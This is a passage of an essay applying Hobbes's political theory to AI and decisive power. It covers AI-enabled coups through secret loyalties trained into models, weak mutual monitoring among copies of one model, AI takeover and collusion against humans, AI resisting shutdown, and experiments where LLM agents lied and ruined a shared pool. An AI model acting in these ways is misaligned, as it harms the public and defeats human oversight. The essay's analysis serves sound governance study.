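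*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects on these grounds to using AI to dominate other countries. It argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so the strategy may be fundamentally flawed. Amodei is less sure that such systems will want power. He rejects the theory that training must produce a desire for it, but he says that AI models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. A developer that relies on AI for protection therefore has reason to worry even if it isn't certain that the AI is disloyal.

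Rulers used to deal with untrustworthy guards by employing several units that disliked each other. A developer could likewise set different AI systems to watch one another, and this might work quite well if the systems really differed. Copies of the same model would probably be poor at catching each other because they share the same weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one would work on all of them.

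### Coups without soldiers

An AI could change politics inside one country without making its owner safe from the whole world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy the buildings, and officials have to carry out the new government's orders. In August 1991 the men who tried to take over the Soviet government ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers and officials, refusals like this could no longer stop a coup.

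Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this might happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and the civil service with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its systems before the government bought them, and the loyalty might pass to later systems, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

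The secret loyalty is the most troubling of these because it would work without anybody choosing to give the plotter power. It is technically similar to the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but a loyalty that lasted through thousands of unforeseen situations would be much harder to build than a behavior that depends on a date.

In late 2026 the argument is still mostly about the future. People hold nearly all the weapons, and a general who told his troops to stand aside for the machines would still need their cooperation. The plotter would also have to trust the AI with enough power to take the country, and the AI might not hand the country over. If its makers successfully train it to refuse unlawful orders, AI could be a more reliable obstacle to a coup than frightened conscripts. So AI removes the old check, the need for other people's cooperation, only if the person who wants power also controls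 how the AI is trained, or if nobody has looked carefully at who controls the training.

A successful plotter would be nearly invulnerable to his own subjects, at least while the machines obeyed him. Other states could still threaten him, but that would be little comfort to his subjects, since foreign governments seldom go to war to rescue another country's citizens.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

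Kings have usually had some reason to look after their people, because they live on the people's work. Two 2025 works argue that AI could remove this reason even if nobody plans a coup.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need for an educated and productive population, and many neglect theirs. If AI did most of the work in an economy, governments and companies would get their income from the machines, and investing in people would no longer pay. They would then be like the invulnerable agent who has a machine that can do the farmers' work as cheaply as the farmers.

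*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that can happen without anyone intending harm. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and buying things, and also without trying, because states need taxpayers and soldiers and companies need staff. As AI takes over these roles, the unintentional influence fades, and votes and purchases become easier to ignore. The losses reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need many workers may use their profits to press for laws that suit them. Each decision to use AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, because competitors will use it anyway.

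The strongest counterexample is Norway, which found oil in 1969 and has used the money well. Norwegians already had the vote and honest courts, so the government could not ignore them just because it no longer needed all their taxes. This shows that people can keep their influence after rulers stop needing their work. But a vote matters only if officials and soldiers will act on the result, so the argument about coups makes Norway's example less reassuring. Oman, which had only three schools in 1970, is a more ambiguous case. A new sultan took power that year, while the government was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and began to spend the oil money on schools, roads and hospitals. He may well have wanted to do so anyway, but he also had rebels to win over, which an invulnerable ruler would not need to do.

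Economists can also object that people would still find work, since even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can be worth hiring for tasks the machines aren't available to do. But the wage might be too low to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, even though the animals could pull as well as before.

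A more hopeful reply is that generosity would become cheap. If AI made an economy twenty times as large, its owners could give everyone today's average income for 5 per cent of the total. States already support many people whose work they do not need, above all pensioners. They do so partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old, and these reasons might not survive. Sympathy might survive, and it would not have to be strong to persuade owners to give up 5 per cent. But it would have to last, because people who had lost all other influence could do nothing if the next owner felt differently.

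### How large a lead would it take?

The most familiar name for the position that worries these writers is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead in technology and other things great enough for "complete world domination". He thought one project would probably gain this advantage if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond human ability within days, because nobody would have time to catch up. If the change took decades, he thought several projects would probably go through it together.

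Later writers use the term a little differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely, which is close to Hobbes's irresistible power. It adds that it is not at all clear that such an advantage will be possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of lead. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most ways but would still fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would not fear those either, and so would be invulnerable.

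In late 2026 the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have public models of broadly similar strength. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the gaps exactly.

A lead of a few months may not give an AI developer a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels. They suggest that dominating a rival may take a lead as large as level 30 against level 15, whereas people who expect a decisive advantage often seem to assume that, at some point, being one level ahead is enough. Past general-purpose technologies spread slowly into armies, and military strength still depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that if AI spreads gradually through economies,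 as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that leads in developing it need not gain a decisive military advantage.

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two laboratories each gain one level of ability a month, and one is three months, or three levels, ahead. Now suppose that at a certain level AI becomes able to do the research itself, and progress becomes ten times as fast. The leader gains thirty levels in the three months before its rival reaches that point, so the same three-month lead is now a gap of thirty levels.

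This feedback has begun. Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At the beginning of 2026, Amodei thought that AI might be building its own successor without human help within one or two years. Others expect it to take longer. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (Patel, November 2026), Ege Erdil estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that an explosion of this kind would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

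Several things could shrink the gap again. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would slow the leader more than the follower. A follower can also train its own model on answers from the leader's model, or steal the leader's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale where level 5 would keep out the best-equipped state spies. In the example, a rival that stole the newest model in the second month would catch up with the leader that day if it had the chips to run the model and people who could improve it.

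Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely its owners are to lose control of it, in which case no human actor would hold the advantage. This gives governments a good reason not to want such a race, but it doesn't show that nobody will become invulnerable, because the AI itself might.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to any state gaining a decisive advantage, so long as its rivals' missiles would survive a first strike. An article in Lawfare argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if advanced AI leaves rivals able to retaliate, but that everyone is in danger if AI removes that ability, because countries will take great risks to keep it.

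*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, gives a formula for when a nuclear attack is worth the risk. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, *I* the cost of making the attempt and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails. The attacker should strike only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

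Suppose the attempt costs 10 and retaliation would cost 1,000. If the strike is as likely to fail as to succeed, victory would have to be worth 1,020 to justify it. With a 90 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth about 122, and with 99 per cent, only about 20. So the threat of retaliation stops being much of a deterrent only when the attacker is nearly certain of success. The model then leaves retaliation out of the AI race, because it assumes that whoever first gets a sufficiently advanced AI will completely dominate everyone else. With the cost of retaliation, *D*, at zero, victory would have to be worth only 20 even if the chance of success were 50 per cent. But that assumption is in dispute, and the model gives no evidence for it. It shows only how dangerous a race would be if the assumption were true.

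In March 2026 Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours why they expect deterrence to survive in most cases. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever was launched. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. A single surviving submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, its chance of finding all ten would be only about 60 per cent, and it would still have to deal with missiles on trucks and in silos.

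The defender's countermeasures are often cheap. It can play recordings of submarine noise underwater, or drive its missile trucks faster and hide them under netting. It can also prepare for the loss of its government, as Britain does by giving each submarine a sealed letter from the prime minister. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also stress that nobody can rehearse such an attack. A president whose AI reported the position of every Chinese warhead would have to decide whether to risk American cities on its being right. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may help hiders more than searchers by improving military deception.

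Govind Pimpale takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that disarming a nuclear rival has always been possible in principle but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses. By the mid-2030s, he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in it. That country could then afford radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Accurate missiles with small warheads might also cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral inhibition against launching one.

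This looks harder than Pimpale suggests, even on his own figures. In his example, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredth of what it was. The tenfold fall he predicts would only bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the enemy could still add decoys for much less. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to reach. Research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI did all of that for free, rockets would become two or three times cheaper. The rest of the fall would have to come from production, where he points out that some expensive parts contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials. That may be right, but it is the least certain part of his argument. But a country whose economy AI had made ten times larger could afford to spend more on each interceptor than the enemy spends on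 each missile or decoy.

The disagreement is mostly about speed. Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Deterrence holds if states can adapt their forces as fast as the threat grows, but a new class of submarine takes more than a decade to design and build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains why the threat might grow faster than it used to. Trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem was once almost always too expensive, whereas a cheap AI system is worth running even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success. Rivals would see satellites and interceptors going up and have time to respond, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at interpreting data the other side already had.

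Even a successful first strike would not give the winner everything it wanted. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, and that it lost to much weaker enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These cases are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because the Americans withdrew from those wars after losing soldiers, money and support among voters. A power that fought with machines and had no voters to answer to would not face the same pressure, though it might still find a frightened population hard to govern.

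Retaliation also has to threaten something the attacker values. A developer lives in a city and presumably wants to go on living there. An AI system acting for itself might not care about cities, but it would care about power stations, data centres and chip factories for as long as it needed them, and nuclear weapons can destroy those too. So deterrence could work against an AI for the same reason a strike or a power cut could, and it would stop working if the AI learned to do without these things or to protect them.

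Deterrence also protects people unevenly, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. An agent that feared all nine would not be invulnerable by the definition used here, and it might treat them with great care. But a country with no nuclear weapons, and no ally willing to use them for it, would be as powerless against that agent as the Melians were against Athens.

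## What can the others do while they can still make threats?

Until an agent becomes invulnerable, the others can hurt it, so it has Hobbes's reasons to make peace with them and to submit to a sovereign along with them. It loses those reasons once they can no longer hurt it. People who expect an agent to become invulnerable therefore have a limited time to bind it, and they may not know how long they have.

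### Hobbes's argument with a deadline

Hobbes set no deadline for leaving the state of nature. The parties to his covenant stay roughly equal, so if they fail to agree this year, they can try again next year. But if one of them is going to outgrow the rest in power, they have to set up a sovereign over everybody while they can still compel him to obey it.

An early promise from the strongest neighbour is not enough. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that subjects' obligation to a sovereign lasts no longer than his power to protect them. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) quotes this passage when it measures AI governance against Hobbes and four other contract theorists. Suppose the farmers and their strongest neighbour set up a sovereign in spring, and by autumn the neighbour can defeat the sovereign and all the farmers together. The commonwealth then ends, because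 the sovereign can no longer protect anyone from him. To last, a sovereign has to stop any subject from growing that strong.

Hobbes noticed a milder form of this danger. He lists the popularity of a powerful subject among the diseases of a commonwealth, and gives the example of Julius Caesar, who won the affection of his army and made himself master of Rome. He also lists towns rich enough to raise an army, and large numbers of corporations, which he compares to "worms in the entrails of a natural man".

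The deadline also gives people a reason to strike first. In the earlier example, a farmer left in peace has 10, a winner ends up with 16 and a loser with −40. Suppose one farmer will be invulnerable next year, and the others would beat him eight times in ten if they attacked now. Attacking gives them an expected 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 40 = 4.8. Waiting leaves them with 10 if he is peaceful and −40 if he ruins them. Attacking is therefore better if they think the chance that he will ruin them is above 5.2/50, or about 0.10. Between two equal farmers the threshold was 0.49, so people who would trust an equal may attack a rising neighbour who is very probably harmless.

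The rising farmer would expect −28.8 from such an attack, so he would be willing to promise to behave, but nobody could hold him to the promise next year. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). A state that is gaining power cannot commit itself not to use that power later, so its rivals may prefer to fight now. The farmer may do best to hide his growing strength, but the others would be more frightened if they found out.

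All this is very dangerous if the deadline is imaginary. Fearon makes this point about AI in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that if we let ourselves imagine AI with any capability, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on advanced AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. He means this as a reason to think harder about what AI could not do. He expects countries to remain vulnerable to one another's nuclear weapons, and points out that North Korea's own weapons make it quite secure against invasion, although it has 7 per cent of the population of the United States.

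If Fearon is right, there may be no deadline between nuclear powers. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape retaliation has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

### A common power made of AI systems

People might be too weak or too slow to restrain a powerful AI system, but other AI systems might be able to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems pool their power to stop any one of them from dominating the others. He takes the idea partly from Hobbes and partly from Christopher Boehm's work on small societies whose members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. He thinks this may be the best protection against an AI that is already malicious, since laws matter little when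 nobody can enforce them. He also wants developers to build the means for AIs to cooperate openly from the start, unlike the internet's designers, who left out security that engineers have been patching in ever since.

Hendrycks says that his Leviathan works only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and that otherwise "it would be useless". This is Hobbes's threshold for irresistible power. That threshold may be a little too strict, because a coalition with even a modest chance of winning can deter an attack. But Hendrycks also warns that power is often very unequally distributed, and that robust AIs may have few weak points for a coalition to exploit.

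Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, tested whether AI agents would set up a sovereign, using nine agents run by the language model GPT-3.5. Each began with 10 units of land and 2 of food and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or give something away. An agent facing a robber could fight or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate permanently, along with any subordinates of its own, and could expect protection in return.

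In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single superior. This took 21 days in the run that the researchers describe in most detail. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39.1 per cent of all actions before this point to 3.7 per cent after it, while farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 per cent. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to reach this point, apparently because they forgot how often they had lost.

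The result resembles Hobbes's theory partly because the researchers wrote that theory into the instructions, which told the agents that they were self-centred, distrusted strangers, craved status and wanted to avoid a violent death. On an average day, ten units of land produced about five times the food an agent needed, so the agents were not robbing out of hunger. The rules also made every concession permanent and gave subordinates no way to refuse a superior who robbed them. The agents made no general covenant with one another but submitted one at a time to whoever had beaten them, which is how Hobbes thought conquerors become sovereigns.

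Dai and his co-authors also made the agents roughly equal, drawing each agent's strength from a narrow range so that no single agent would dominate early on. By their formula, an agent two standard deviations stronger than average would beat one two standard deviations weaker than average only 69 per cent of the time. To beat an average agent 99 times in 100, an agent would have to be 23 standard deviations stronger than average. The simulation therefore shows how a sovereign can arise among agents who satisfy Hobbes's premise, but gives no evidence about agents who do not.

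Later experiments give a mixed picture of how AI agents govern themselves. In *MASS* (2026), agents spent about 23 per cent of their resources on conflict when they had no government, and less than 10 per cent once leaders had emerged. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that groups of five agents were 22.5 percentage points more likely to survive intact when they could write and enforce their own rules, but only when resources were abundant. *PAVE* (2026) describes a study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents run by models trained to reason at length joined the other group and exploited it. If that pattern holds, AI systems that calculate better may be less willing to submit to a common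 power.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) came closer to testing an invulnerable agent. Four AI agents shared a $120 pool for up to twelve rounds. After each round, whatever remained doubled, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed for good if it fell below $12. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. In one version, a "king" moved last and could take everything that remained, and the other three agents, the "peasants", could not punish it.

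A king who wanted only money still had good reason to hold back. If each peasant took $15, $75 would be left. A king who also took $15 would earn $5 from that and $15 from his share of the remaining $60, and because the pool would refill, he could do this every round. A king who took all $75 would earn $25 once and end the game.

Most of the kings ruined the pool anyway. Averaged over eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds fell by 72.7 per cent when Borah introduced a king, and by 87.3 per cent when the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run among equals and in none with a king, while GPT-4o preserved it in every run with a truthful king. Poor arithmetic does not explain the kings' failures. When Borah separately tested six of the models on whether restraint yields more in the long run, they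 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly.

These are older models, and Borah ran each setting only five times. Still, the results weaken the hope that an invulnerable agent will treat people well because it needs them. The kings needed the pool and mostly destroyed it. The peasants could not talk, punish or join together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a confederacy would have restrained a king.

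An AI Leviathan could also restrain us. Hendrycks says it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against humans, and suggests keeping them dependent on people, as corals and the algae living inside them depend on each other. He admits that we have little to offer advanced AIs and that competition would work against any dependence we built in. Unlike a human sovereign, an AI Leviathan would get its strength from AIs, so it would lose none of that strength if every human stopped obeying. To restrain the strongest AI, it would have to be stronger than any human army, and then we would be living beside an invulnerable agent made up of many AIs. The proposal is much safer if the AIs belong to different owners who can still switch them off, but then it works only while people have that power.

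### Keeping everyone within reach

Another approach leaves states without a sovereign and tries to prevent any of them from dominating the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals should sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. States that expect sabotage would have no reason to make the bid. Hobbes thought that striking first spreads war because nobody knows who will strike next. Under this proposal, states would say in advance which actions would make them strike, and no strikes would be needed if every state avoided those actions.

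The threat works only if rivals can tell when a bid is under way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. A government that cannot see its rival's progress may act too late, or attack a project that posed no danger to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that projects may become very resistant to sabotage. That would leave only the threat of open military attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

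Critics also dispute whether such threats are legitimate. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called them "unilateral and coercive". Defenders reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. In Hobbes's state of nature, each party judges what its own safety requires, so one state has the right to sabotage the project and the other has the right to build and defend it, and his theory doesn't settle which should give way.

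Other writers prefer to reduce the fear itself. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that an ordinary arms treaty would be difficult because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards would keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

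Mutual threats seem most useful for buying time. A balance of threats with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year has about a one in three chance of doing so within twenty years. The balance also mainly protects those who can make the threats. A small country gains if the great powers hold each other back, but it cannot make them do so, and the balance does not protect citizens from their own government.

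### AI as one of the many hands

Davidson and his co-authors feared that AI would free rulers from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, but AI systems could also refuse. In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks for help.

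Suppose a plot needs a thousand people and fails if any one of them refuses. If each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the plot has about one chance in 23,000 of getting everyone's help. If the people are replaced by a thousand copies of one AI system that all decide alike, with a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plot gets all the help it needs 99 times in 100. If the system's chance of refusing is 99 per cent, the plot nearly always fails, even where threats would have frightened human conscripts into helping. So AI refusal could be a much stronger safeguard than human refusal or almost no safeguard, depending on how well the developers trained the system and who controls the training.

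There is little good evidence about how AI systems would behave in a real coup. In work that *PAVE* summarises, Aher and colleagues had GPT models play the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The models went on giving shocks, as most of Milgram's participants had. But these were old models imitating human beings, so the result is better evidence of how people behave than of what a system trained to refuse would do.

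In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even by people who have no right to control it. A plotter who had captured the company could therefore retrain Claude until it obeyed. Anthropic could drop this rule, but an AI that fought off everyone who tried to change it would itself be closer to invulnerable. The better remedy is probably for several companies to train their systems separately and let outsiders inspect the training. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one company, and someone might notice.

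### Slowing the strongest down

Hobbes wanted a sovereign to keep watch on subjects who were too powerful. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, would do something similar to the leading developers while governments can still give them orders. The American think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

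In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law on frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would make the companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

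Such a wait could do a lot to stop a short lead from growing. Suppose people need 90 days to build a new model, AI cuts this to 9 days, and one developer gets this speedup 90 days before its rival. Without a rule, it could build ten generations of models in that time. A 14-day wait would make each generation take 23 days, so it could build about four. With a 60-day wait, each would take 69 days, and it could finish only one. This example somewhat overstates the rule's effect, because some work on the next model would continue during the wait. But the lead still shrinks even though the rule treats both developers alike, because the same wait slows the faster developer proportionally more.

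Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States' lead over China is far shorter. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

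This disagreement is about the proviso in Hobbes's second law of nature, that nobody has to disarm alone. A government can enforce a waiting period on companies in its own territory because it is already their sovereign. No one can enforce it on both the United States and China, so each would need to check for itself that the other was complying. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing talks to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. I think this is the most useful of the late-2026 proposals, because a deal that nobody can check would give each side Hobbes's reason to break it first.

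### Trade with an AI that can still lose

Some writers would give a powerful AI reasons to be peaceful instead of trying to restrain it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and an AI with goals of its own would be in something like a prisoner's dilemma. People would want to switch it off or retrain it before it could hurt them, and the AI, expecting this, would want to act first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI with these rights could gain more from trading than from fighting, and every fair exchange would give both sides a reason to make another. They think a bare right not to be switched off would do less to keep the peace, because people would gain little by respecting it.

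In Hobbes's terms, the proposal would admit the AI to the commonwealth. Courts would enforce contracts between humans and the AI against either party. The proposal does not require anyone to know whether the AI has good values, which is a great advantage when nobody can be sure.

Giving an AI legal rights works only while the courts can compel it, and the rights may shorten that time. An AI that can own property can buy data centres, power stations and robots, the things it would need to manage without people. People could forbid it to own the most dangerous of these, but the more they forbade, the less it would gain from trade. Its good behaviour would be weak evidence of its intentions, because an AI that expected to be invulnerable in ten years would have good reason to pay its debts until then.

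For now, people are the stronger side. They can delete an AI's copies, change its goals and pass a law taking away its property, so an AI would have to trust any promise they made not to. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native nations, which suggests that a strong party may break such promises when they become inconvenient. If people broke theirs, an AI would learn that it was safe only out of their reach.

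### Choosing a ruler nobody could dismiss

People could also choose to let a superintelligent AI rule and rely on its wisdom and goodwill. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a public debate in November 2026 over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cited a report that some people inside Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and now leads AI at Meta, warned against such a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

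Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

Hobbes gives the best argument for a handover. People who expect war without a ruler gain by submitting to almost any ruler who keeps the peace. If some agent is going to become invulnerable whatever they do, it may be better to choose a well-meaning one now than to have a worse one later. Hobbes denied that subjects could ever rightly depose their sovereign, but his sovereign was a man or an assembly of men, and subjects could stop obeying a bad enough one, as the English had recently shown. They could not remove a superintelligent ruler with its own machines. On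 Hobbes's view, subjects whom it failed to protect would be free to look for another protector, but there might be none.

Almost everyone accepts that AI may do particular tasks, so the dispute is over when doing tasks becomes ruling. Amodei distinguishes the two, and Castro comments that the industry finds them increasingly hard to separate. Hobbes made a similar distinction between command and counsel in chapter 25 of *Leviathan*. Someone who commands expects obedience because he wills it, whereas someone who counsels gives reasons based on the listener's own good, and the listener may refuse. By this test, an AI that recommends a budget is giving counsel. But if nobody understands the budget well enough to reject it, or a minister who rejects it always loses office, the AI's advice works much like a command.

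Chapter 7 of *De Cive* also offers a test for temporary rulers. If a people appoints a ruler for a limited time but keeps fixed times and places for meeting, as the Romans did when they appointed a dictator, the people remains sovereign and the ruler is only its chief minister. If the people can meet only when the ruler allows it, it has given him sovereignty, even if it appointed him for a single year. An AI government with a ten-year term would pass this test only if people could still meet, count their votes and switch the system off without its help.
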